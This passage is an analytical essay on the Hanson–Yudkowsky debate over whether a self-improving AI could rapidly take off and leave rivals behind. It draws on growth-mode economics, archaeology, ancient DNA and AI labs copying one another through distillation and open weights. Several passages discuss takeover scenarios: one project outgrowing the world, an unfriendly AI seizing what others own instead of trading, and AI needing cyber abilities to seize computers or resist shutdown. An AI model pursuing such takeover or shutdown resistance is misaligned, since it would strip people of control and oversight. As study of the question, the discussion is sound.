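Stone tools give a much longer record, which begins when hominin brains were hardly bigger than a chimpanzee's. The oldest known examples, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the distribution of known sites that hominins began flaking stone on purpose around 3.9 million years ago. The next well-known tradition, the Oldowan, consists mostly of simple sharp flakes. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap among dated African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins had ever lost the skill. If they are right, hominins handed down a technique for more than a million years while barely improving it, so passing on skills was evidently not enough to make culture accumulate.

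In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault measured how stone toolmaking improved over the past 3.3 million years by counting the steps it took to make the tools. They compared these counts with those for tools made by other primates and by inexperienced people who flaked stone without instruction in experiments. Until about 1.8 million years ago, making a tool took roughly two to four steps. For the next 1.2 million years it took four to seven, which was still about what individuals could manage unaided. Toolmakers clearly exceeded that level only after about 600,000 years ago, with sequences of up to 18 steps. Paige and Perreault concluded that hominins had come to depend on cumulative culture by then.

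Other evidence points to a similar date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when toolmakers began producing fine handaxes and fixing stone points to wooden shafts. Modern people find these techniques very hard to learn just by watching. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* interprets some of the handaxes from Jaljulia in Israel the same way, because their makers prepared the stone with a method that combines several older ideas.

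These dates don't match the growth of the brain in a way that fits either side's account perfectly. Between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, brain volume roughly doubled, in Gingerich's figures, but toolmaking gained only two or three steps, far less than a threshold at that brain size would predict. When brains started growing again, about 700,000 years ago, tools did become much more elaborate. Hominins may have reached a point where a better brain helped far more than before, as Yudkowsky believed. Or they may have accumulated enough skills to make a bigger brain a net advantage, as Henrich's account would have it. Both accounts predict that brains and tools should advance together, and the dates are too coarse to show which changed first. In the last 300,000 years, tools kept improving while brain volume hardly changed, so most of that improvement must have come from culture.

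The shape of the curve depends partly on what one counts. *Complexity and technological evolution* criticises the common assumption that technology always grows more complex, and shows that some of the studies cited for it measured something else, such as the number of scientific discoveries. Stone is also only the part of the record that usually survives. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, waterlogged ground preserved two logs that someone had notched to fit together about 476,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*. Archaeologists would not have expected carpentry from the stone tools of that period.

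## Humans as one of several jumps in the growth rate

Hanson's other answer to the chimpanzee argument was that the arrival of humans, whatever put them ahead, was one of several occasions when growth became much faster. Farming and industry came next, and he expected at least one more such jump. If he was right, people forecasting AI should give farming and industry as much weight as human origins, and neither farming nor industry left one small group in control of everything.

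### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson tried to describe two million years of economic history with a few steady growth rates. A quantity grows exponentially if it keeps doubling in the same length of time, and Hanson called a long period of such growth a growth mode.

Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so Hanson relied on the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had estimated it from population. When people live close to subsistence, income per head hardly changes, so total output follows the number of people. DeLong's oldest population figures came from a 1960 article, and Hanson replaced them with two newer ones, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million people 750,000 years ago. These were the only two of the 54 points in his series from before 10,000 BC.

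He then fitted curves by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10 per cent error counted equally in any period. His simplest model added exponential curves, as if an old and a new economy grew side by side without affecting each other and the faster one eventually became larger. A sum of four curves fitted well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era. Hanson preferred a version with three curves, which combines an old economy *x* and a new one *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch more sudden, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. He estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which helped farming and drew workers from it.

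| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Speedup over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | More than 9.2 |

The odd-looking date of 2020 follows from the very gradual last transition. In this model, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000 and was still only halfway to its full industrial speed.

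The first row matters most for the comparison with chimpanzees. Hanson had no figures for output before humans, so he used the size of the largest animal brains. The mass of the largest animal had doubled about every 70 million years and brain size relative to the body about every 50 million, which together imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years. He acknowledged that this was not obviously growth in output. The 152-fold speedup at human origins therefore compares brain growth with population growth, while the figures for farming and industry compare output with output. If he had used the number of apes instead, and it had shown no long-term trend, the speedup would have been infinite. His finding that all three jumps were about the same size therefore rests on the farming and industry jumps.

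The hunting mode is also uncertain. It depends on the two early estimates and on a figure of about four million people around 10,000 BC. These three points lie close to a single exponential curve, with doubling times of roughly 220,000 years in the first interval and 250,000 in the second, but they can't show whether growth was steady in between. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a page for his graduate course in economic history, now begins with 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago, the number Hanson had put at two million years ago. If the population grew from 10,000 to four million between then and the start of farming, it doubled about every 7,000 years, some thirty times as fast as in Hanson's hunting mode. Farming would then have sped growth up only about eightfold. DeLong's figure may refer to a temporary low point, or to the ancestors of people alive today rather than to everybody at the time,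 but the result still depends heavily on a few guesses.

In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" and proposed testing the model against archaeology. If foraging was a single mode, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, and growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until the farming economy was growing at nearly its full rate 5,000 years ago. He welcomed the evidence that modern behaviour had built up gradually in Africa. The long standstill in stone toolmaking before this buildup fits his model less well, though tools may be a poor guide to population.

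### The next doubling time

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as one of the last three had. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 152, 246 and 144 gives doubling times of 15, 9 and 16 days. He described this as "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of Hanson's forecast comes from his choice of model. The version with four curves counts the doubling times of 58 and 15 years as separate modes, and its last two speedups were only about fifteenfold and fourfold. Applying the four past speedups to a doubling time of 15 years gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and four years. The two models fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, so the data hardly favour the dramatic forecast over the milder one. The abstract of a later version of the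 paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

The model used in the debate combined the two estimates. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted the speedup at industry as 60-fold, which assumes a doubling time of 15 years. But a further 60- to 250-fold speedup gives his forecast of "a week to a month" only if it starts from the shorter doubling time of 6.3 years, which yields 9 to 38 days. His forecast was therefore faster than his stated figures implied.

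Hanson also tested his method on data up to 1900. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-curve model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the timing was less reliable than the rates. His estimates of when the next mode would arrive also differ widely. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains, it will end in 2072.

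Even a transition as gradual as the last one would be quick. In a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson imagined world economic growth rising from 6 per cent in 2040 to 8 per cent in 2042, 14 in 2043, 50 in 2044, 150 in 2045 and 500 in 2046. He suggested that each growth mode begins when the previous one reaches a certain scale. Farming needed enough foragers living close together, and industry needed enough farmers. This is also a threshold theory, but the threshold is the size of an economy, which no single project controls.

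### Hanson's test of Yudkowsky's theory

On 23 June 2008, in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson tried to derive a prediction about history from Yudkowsky's account of it. Yudkowsky had distinguished object-level innovations, which are better products such as a sharper tooth or a better plough, from meta-level innovations, which improve the process that finds better products. His standard example of a meta-level innovation is sex, because it lets natural selection combine useful genes from different parents. He had written that such changes are rare, and that after one of them "everything proceeds faster from there".

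Hanson took this to imply that the largest speedups should have come from new kinds of optimization process, such as natural selection or human brains with culture, and the next largest from improvements to an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science. Everything else should have mattered much less.

The fossil record did not clearly support this ranking. Hanson listed five dramatic events from it: the first cells, the first thread-like bacteria, the first single-celled organisms with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and animals. None belonged to the first level and at most two to the second. He admitted that fossils are a poor guide to the most important innovations. His better evidence was that humans, farming and industry had brought speedups of similar size, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require that the human speedup was much larger than the other two.

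Hanson also disputed what caused the jumps. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought farming began when people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared at many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guessed that the decisive change came when specialists formed networks, which needed a large and dense economy. If improvements to the process of discovery mattered less than Yudkowsky thought, an AI's ability to rewrite itself might also matter less. The AI could have that ability without "the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

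In the comments, Yudkowsky said that farming had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. In his account, people with language and foresight noticed that seeds grow into plants, some regions then fed a hundred times as many people on a poorer diet, and the surplus supported governments, cities and specialists, who invented writing. Like Hanson, he put writing after farming, and he treated farming as important mainly because it multiplied the number of brains at work. Hanson asked why anybody should expect meta-level changes to cause future speedups if they had not caused past ones.

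Yudkowsky replied five months later, in two posts on 21 November. In "Observing Optimization" he argued that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. If a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy and hunts 20 per cent better, and the number of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves will replace the old ones and there will be fewer wolves than before. Similarly, better weapons do not raise the number of people a region can feed. Yudkowsky would rather have measured how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, or how much complexity a species can maintain. He pointed out that biologists had argued for decades about whether evolution makes progress at all, since a liver fluke, a parasite that passes through a snail and a sheep, has a more complicated life than a frog.

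The objection is weak for farming and industry. Both made it possible to feed more people, and Hanson had argued that population is a fair measure of ability when extra output turns into extra people. The objection is stronger for the first humans. Hanson's four million foragers were only a few times as numerous as chimpanzees probably were a century ago, but they had spread over six continents and lived in deserts and on tundra, where no ape could survive. Population growth reflects little of that difference, the one Yudkowsky wanted to explain.

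Yudkowsky also wrote that a series of growth modes is "a pure phenomenology, not itself a causal model", meaning it describes what happened without explaining it. Hanson's curves show when growth sped up, but not whether the innovations responsible also made later ones easier to find. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky said this depended on how hard a question he was trying to answer. He needed a close fit between his ideas and data to forecast a doubling time, but not to answer an easy question such as whether there should be rabbit fossils in rocks older than the first animals.

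In "Life's Story Continues", Yudkowsky broke the speed of optimization into three parts: how good the nearby possibilities are, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the process uses them. He then applied this to Hanson's events. Cells opened up a rich new range of designs because the chemicals inside a membrane share the same fate, but he thought it a matter of taste whether they also counted as a meta-level change. DNA blurred the line further, and he joked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". He considered animals a huge object-level innovation. He insisted that his view allowed for large innovations of either kind, and said meta-level ones were rare because evolution can't plan ahead. Sex, for example, could not spread just because it would speed up evolution a thousand generations later. It also had to help its carriers almost at once.

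This answers Hanson's test, but if ordinary innovations can also have huge effects, a history of large jumps neither supports nor refutes the theory. Yudkowsky then expected self-improving AI to have dramatic effects because no earlier process had rewritten itself so thoroughly, and the past can't show how large those effects would be. Hanson had shown that the history of growth was not evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast, though he had not refuted it.

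### Which past events to reason from

The dispute about measurement rested on a disagreement about which past events resemble the arrival of AI. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson listed animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He recommended an outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases, because people who reason from the details of a plan usually underestimate how fast their errors add up.

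Yudkowsky objected to using one record for such different innovations. In June he had compared a self-improving AI with a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. He thought the drugs might leave the economy doubling every seven years, while the AI could go much faster than Hanson's doubling every month, so it made no sense to him to give both the same forecast. Hanson replied that his estimate did not depend on what the next big innovation was, and that he was unsure which one would bring which rate. That position is consistent, but it makes his estimate an average over possibilities. Somebody who learns that the next innovation is a self-improving AI has good reason to move away from that average.

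In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" Hanson defended his choice with the example of a hammer. Its volume and mass matter to somebody carrying it in a tool kit, while its length and conductivity matter to somebody holding it up in a thunderstorm. Two objects can be alike for one purpose and different for another, so a comparison is not deep or superficial in general. Hanson thought economists had found the features that matter for the spread and growth of innovations, and that humans, farming and industry were alike in those features.

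Yudkowsky's reply, "Whence Your Abstractions?", gave two reasons to expect Socrates to die after drinking hemlock. Other people have died from it, and it contains coniine, which stops nerves from working muscles. The second reason would hold even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, and Yudkowsky thought only this kind of reasoning could be trusted for something as new as self-improving AI. He wrote that to use one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's scenario was itself about growth, since it described a system whose abilities depended mainly on its knowledge and which sped up because of a stronger feedback loop. Thousands of researchers, he said, had spent decades testing ideas about such systems.

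Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds. In "What Core Argument?" Hanson asked why anyone should accept that list instead of his own. Yudkowsky's reason was that each of these events began a new kind of process for finding designs, whereas farmers and industrialists had the same brains as the foragers before them. This is a good reason to doubt that farming is a close parallel. But his list contains only two events, he had not measured the speedup at either, and he did not show that a third such event would have to be as large.

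The argument continued in 2010, when Yudkowsky complained in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* about what he called "reference class tennis", in which each side can keep answering the other with a different set of past cases. One reader had dismissed the singularity because people who expect a new world have always been wrong, while Hanson had used other past cases to predict a singularity of his own. Hanson objected that he had spent more time than most people answering Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his answers had included much more than a projection from the last three jumps.

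The origin of humans is the only event on both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's lists, so neither could fairly ignore it. Farming and industry are the only speedups that anyone has measured consistently. They are better evidence about how fast an economy can change than about what happens when the minds doing the work also change.

### How much growth a foom would need

Hanson's model also shows why he found a foom so hard to believe. He thought it would require one machine to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. In his model, the whole human economy doubled only about 26 times, or just under eight orders of magnitude, across all three growth modes from two million years ago to 2000.

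About half of the twenty orders of magnitude is the gap between one person and everyone on Earth, which is reasonable to include if an AI must outproduce the world to take it over. The other half assumes that the AI starts out ten orders of magnitude less capable than a person, and Hanson gave no reason for that assumption.

Yudkowsky's range was 7 to 20 doublings. The lower figure is less than the growth of any one mode in Hanson's table, and the higher one is about three-quarters of all the doublings in economic growth up to 2000. At the doubling times Hanson forecast, 9 to 16 days, an economy would grow that much in two to ten months. Growth of twenty orders of magnitude, or about 66 doublings, would take less than three years if the mode lasted long enough, although no mode so far has gone through nearly that many. On these figures, the two men disagree mostly about whether a single project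 could grow that much while everybody else stayed behind.

### Rough data and rival curves

Other researchers often fit the same history with hyperbolic growth instead of a series of jumps. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. A larger population has more ideas, the ideas make it possible to feed more people, and those people have still more ideas. In the simplest version, every doubling of output also doubles the growth rate. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

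In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing since the 1960s. Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* describes a similar break in economic output. Its doubling time fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but then the trend broke. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth since the middle of the twentieth century has been far below the earlier trend.

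The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled the growth rate of world output as *s* times *y*^*B*, where *y* is output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and accelerates towards infinity if *B* is above zero. Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could alter the later path of growth. Using data since 10,000 BC, he estimated a *B* of 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. He did not believe in infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Growth might surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

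On Roodman's chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a single line. If that is right, growth has no separate modes, and an average speedup per jump is not meaningful. Hanson had also tried a hyperbolic curve, which had an average error of 10 per cent, against 1.7 for his own model, and reached infinity in 2004. But his model had eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola had three, and a curve with more parameters will nearly always fit better.

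Roodman criticised this way of comparing models in the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He wrote that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if its author can attribute every mismatch to error. A proper test requires stating how large the errors should be and whether they may follow a pattern. Roodman's own model passed this test only in part. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave about a one in ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He called it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, as Hanson believed. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account of the work, he credited Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over so long a period.

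Ben Garfinkel tested the hyperbolic hypothesis for the period from the start of farming to the twentieth century. Using population data up to 1700, he found that the exponent corresponding to *B* could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so steady exponential growth was quite possible. He gave this result little weight because the data were so bad. Population figures for most of the world before 1800 are guesses, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15 per cent. He thought that human evolution and changes in climate probably explained most of the variation in population before farming, which would mean that Hanson's hunting mode reflects a mixture of unrelated causes.

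Paul Christiano, who later argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff, disagreed in the comments. Population grew about fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. If it had grown equally fast since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied 13,000-fold before the year 0, far more than anyone believes. He concluded that growth had sped up between the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson's model can explain part of this speedup, because farmers were a minority until about 4900 BC. Christiano accepted that the change from finding food to growing it was a real break, but he was less sure about industry. Historians have so many explanations for industrialization that he suspected it was a gradual change with several causes.

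*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these increases became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that the additive pattern holds across countries and periods and matches professional forecasts better than the exponential one. This does not directly refute Hanson, because productivity is not the same as total output. But Philippon found three changes of pace where Hanson saw one industrial transition, so the number of jumps in history depends partly on what one measures.

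### What growth in 2025 and 2026 can show

World output grew by a little over 3 per cent in 2025, and at the start of 2026 forecasters expected similar growth that year. At this rate the economy doubles in about 22 years. According to Roodman, it doubled between 2000 and 2019.

These figures do count against one part of Hanson's preferred model. With his parameters, the world economy should have grown about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019 and by nearly 6 per cent in 2025, as its doubling time fell towards 6.3 years. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because the DeLong series that Hanson used includes an allowance for new kinds of goods that official statistics mostly leave out. However, the allowance adds less than a percentage point a year, too little to close the gap. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a message to a mailing list in March 2000, had already called the figure of 6.3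 years questionable and preferred 15 or 58. A 150- to 250-fold speedup would shorten today's doubling time to about one to two months.

Roodman's curve does no better. Without the random shocks, it is a hyperbola with a *B* of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, which implies growth of about 8 per cent in 2025. Actual growth is much slower, so either the long acceleration has ended or the world economy has fallen well behind it.

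Ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026 is poor evidence, however, about whether AI will start a new growth mode. In Hanson's picture, a new economy grows inside the old one for some time before it shows in total growth. An industry that makes up a thousandth of world output and doubles every year adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year, 0.2 in its second and 0.4 in its third, while world growth often varies by half a point from one year to the next. Christiano described a later stage, in which an automated sector that doubles every one to two years reaches a tenth of the economy and adds around 5 points a year to growth, then around 10 a year or two later. Total growth would look the same whether one company or a thousand owned that sector.

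## Why chimpanzees gained nothing, and whether AI rivals would

A large jump in one group's ability doesn't have to leave others behind. If early humans had been able to pass their better brains on to other apes, several species might now share a technological civilization, and Yudkowsky's example would show a takeoff that was fast but not local. Hanson thought chimpanzees gained nothing for a simple reason that would not apply to rival AI projects.

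### The species barrier

In a comment under "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky's dialogue of 23 November 2008, Hanson argued that chimpanzees gained nothing because useful genes almost never cross from one species to another. Chimpanzees had no way to acquire protohumans' key brain innovations, which could spread only as humans multiplied and took over territory. Humans, however, can also copy innovations by imitating each other and explaining things. Languages, customs and incompatible standards slow this copying, but it has always limited how far the first people with an innovation could get ahead. Hanson asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

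The previous day, in "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson had used the same idea to compare the great transitions. Life left dead matter far behind, and humans did the same to other animals, because information could hardly leak across those boundaries. "Leaky farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads," he wrote. At Jane Street he said that humans simply displaced the competition, while only about half of the spread of farming came from farmers taking over territory. The other half came from locals who copied and interbred with them. Industry gave Edinburgh an early advantage and northern Europe a bigger one, but the industrial regions needed each other and everyone else could copy them.

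After the debate, Hanson noted that those who are behind can also gain by supplying something the leader wants. Cattle and wheat have gained greatly from humans in this way, at least in numbers, without acquiring any human abilities. Chimpanzees had little that humans wanted except the forests they lived in.

Hanson expected plenty of leakage in his own scenario, in which companies race to make the first brain emulation. Nobody would finance an attempt with a one per cent chance of success if it cost a trillion dollars, but at under a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would go broke, and the others would learn from their failures. The winner could hardly be much more than a year ahead. It would use that time to make its emulations cheaper to run, then start selling them once they undercut human wages, because the revenue would be irresistible even at the risk of more leaks. Its owners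 might make trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not expect anyone to take over the world.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that organisations often keep technical secrets for months, as Google and the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies had, and that armed forces had kept some for much longer. He argued that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but that its security against Germany was better. An emulation project, he added, could avoid disloyal staff by making a million copies of one loyal expert. Hanson replied that he had never said that nobody keeps secrets, only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. He also doubted that the copies would stay loyal, since even twins fight.

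Hanson's reply is true, but doing better than chimpanzees is a very low bar, since they picked up almost nothing. A rival that learns the leader's secret after the leader has won is no better off than the chimpanzees were. So it matters how long copying takes compared with how fast the leader grows.

### Neanderthals, farmers and mill workers

The barrier to interbreeding was weaker between human species than between humans and chimpanzees. The ancestors of Neanderthals and of modern humans separated more than half a million years ago. In 2010 Richard Green, Svante Pääbo and colleagues published a draft Neanderthal genome and concluded that the two groups had interbred. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, mostly from interbreeding between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. Some of it was useful, including variants that affect the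 skin and the immune system. A gene variant that helps Tibetans live at high altitude came from the Denisovans, another extinct group.

But those genes went to the side that won. In 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues studied five late Neanderthals, four of whom probably lived after modern humans had reached Europe, and found no recent modern human ancestry in any of them. Genes could pass in that direction, because much earlier interbreeding had given Neanderthals a new Y chromosome from the modern human line. Late Neanderthals may also have copied tools and ornaments from modern humans, although archaeologists dispute this. They had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether modern humans owed their success to better brains, larger numbers or luck, but some leakage between two groups doesn't guarantee that both survive.

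Ancient DNA also provides a test of Hanson's estimate that about half of farming's spread came from copying. Where farming began, people do seem to have learned it from one another. Michal Feldman and colleagues reported in 2019 that early farmers in central Anatolia got 80 to 90 per cent of their ancestry from local hunter-gatherers. The first farmers of the Levant and those of Iran's Zagros mountains were genetically very different, and each group descended largely from the hunter-gatherers of its own region, so crops and know-how must have passed between peoples who had rarely mixed.

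Farming spread through most of Europe mainly by migration rather than copying. The first European farmers descended mainly from Anatolian migrants, and only a few per cent of their ancestry came from local foragers. Over the next two thousand years or so, this share rose to around a fifth or a quarter in some regions, including Spain. There is little sign that the farmers who arrived in Britain around 4000 BC mixed with the people already there. Hanson's estimate therefore overstates the role of copying in Europe, though it may be about right for the Near East. European foragers had the same kind of brain as the farmers and often lived near them for centuries. But most didn't take up farming, or did so too late to leave many descendants, because farming populations grew so much faster.

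Even so, no single group of European farmers gained control. They lived in many competing communities, and people in China, Mexico and New Guinea developed farming independently. Hanson would expect this, because a new way of life can displace an old one almost completely without giving any one group control.

Industrial technology spread faster, although Britain passed laws to prevent it. Skilled artisans could not legally emigrate until 1824, and Parliament restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater trained in an English cotton mill, memorised how the machines worked, sailed to America in 1789 and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island. Belgium, France and Germany industrialised within decades, and Japan did so in the late nineteenth century. Other countries could not copy the technology so freely because Britain and its rivals had colonised them. Hanson conceded at Jane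 Street that northern Europe came closer than Edinburgh to taking over the world, though he thought it had not really done so. A lead of a few generations was enough to give Europeans control over a large part of the world, and that lead shrank once others could copy the technology.

### AI projects as species

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (3 December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that improvements to an AI would stay where they were made, for much the same reason that useful genes stay within a species. At the time, someone writing a chess program could get a database of old games, but nobody sold knowledge that a program could plug into its own thinking. He imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages. This would make it hard for them to share knowledge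 even if they ran the same code, and much harder if they had different designs. It would usually be easier for an AI to take the raw data and learn everything again.

He thought changes to an AI's own code would be just as hard to trade. An AI could sell a very general insight, such as a new algorithm, but only to a buyer able to understand it and build it in. Such a buyer could do AI research itself, and Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to begin at about that point. AIs too simple to trade improvements would therefore take off alone, and AIs able to trade them would appear too late to make a difference.

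At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that AI projects "look a lot like species", which share genes internally but otherwise develop separately. He expected the first real AI to be a prototype built by a single research team, perhaps using published ideas. Hanson thought this described a field that was still young. In "Shared AI Wins" he pointed out that new technologies begin in many forms, such as steam cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on a few standards. He argued that researchers who want to publish papers can ignore compatibility, but an industry can't. A car industry, unlike someone inventing a car, has to match its cars to roads, filling stations and repair shops.

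They also disagreed about how much companies leak. Hanson said a software firm that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that its secrets will leave with its employees, because it learns from other firms in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that this was a weak form of publication, not a trade. He saw published research and proprietary research, but no group of leading firms that shared discoveries only among themselves. When an audience member suggested that developers have good reasons to release partial results, Yudkowsky said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. The audience laughed, but a project can use others' published work while withholding its own, an advantage no species ever had.

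Yudkowsky added that people would lose out even if AIs traded improvements with each other, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. He compared humans in an economy of AIs to "a country that no one can invest in". Hanson asked why an unfriendly AI would not use its innovations to trade with people instead of fighting them.

Hanson's question relies on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's theory that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write a report or design a machine part in a minute, while a person needs a day for the report and a year for the part. If the person writes the report, the AI can spend the minute it saves on another part. Yudkowsky answered that trading itself takes time and effort. If the AI needs two minutes to brief the person and check the report, it loses a minute and would do better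 to work alone. He thought unemployment exists for the same reason, since employers have to train and supervise people and can't fully trust them. Shulman added that although Ricardo's theory shows that trading beats working separately, somebody strong enough to take everything the other side owns may gain more by doing so.

Chimpanzees fit this argument well, but an AI company's usual rivals do not, because they have staff who understand the leading company's work, computers that can run its programs, and customers of their own.

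### What rivals have copied

Yudkowsky said his argument assumed that AI would stay much as it was in 2008, with every project using its own design, and that anyone who expected this to change would have to make the case. Hanson was right that it would change. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Google's competitors built on it. Raschka's 2025 comparison of open models shows how far their designs had converged.

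Know-how also moved with people, as it had in Slater's time. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October 2026 that the two companies' models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was a little behind, tied with another Anthropic model.

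Companies have also worked out what their competitors did not publish. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the method in detail. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well on many tests, along with a description of its training. But a model can score well on tests without being as useful, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think two later Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

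Yudkowsky was right that learned abilities are hard to move directly. A model's abilities are spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can cut an ability out of OpenAI's model and paste it into Alibaba's. But the two models don't need to share internal concepts for one to learn from the other, because both can read and write text. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train another model on them.

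AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how Chinese teams train their models on answers from American ones. In a paper from November 2024, two months after o1 first appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 of o1's answers and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that a Chinese team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

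According to the same investigation, distillation can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do and doesn't remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. An American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official's view implies that followers need access to the leader's models. If distillation is only one factor, followers can find many of the same improvements themselves, and a leader could not stop them just by cutting off access, which would do more to weaken Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff.

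### How far behind the followers are

Many companies publish the weights of their models, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify a copy. Chimpanzees never had this kind of access to a human brain. The time these "open-weight" models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly advances leak to rivals, though some of the catching up comes from independent discovery rather than copying.

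Open models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, using data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish half the time. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Cybersecurity is one of the abilities an AI would need to seize computers or resist being shut down, so a general average may understate the leads that matter most.

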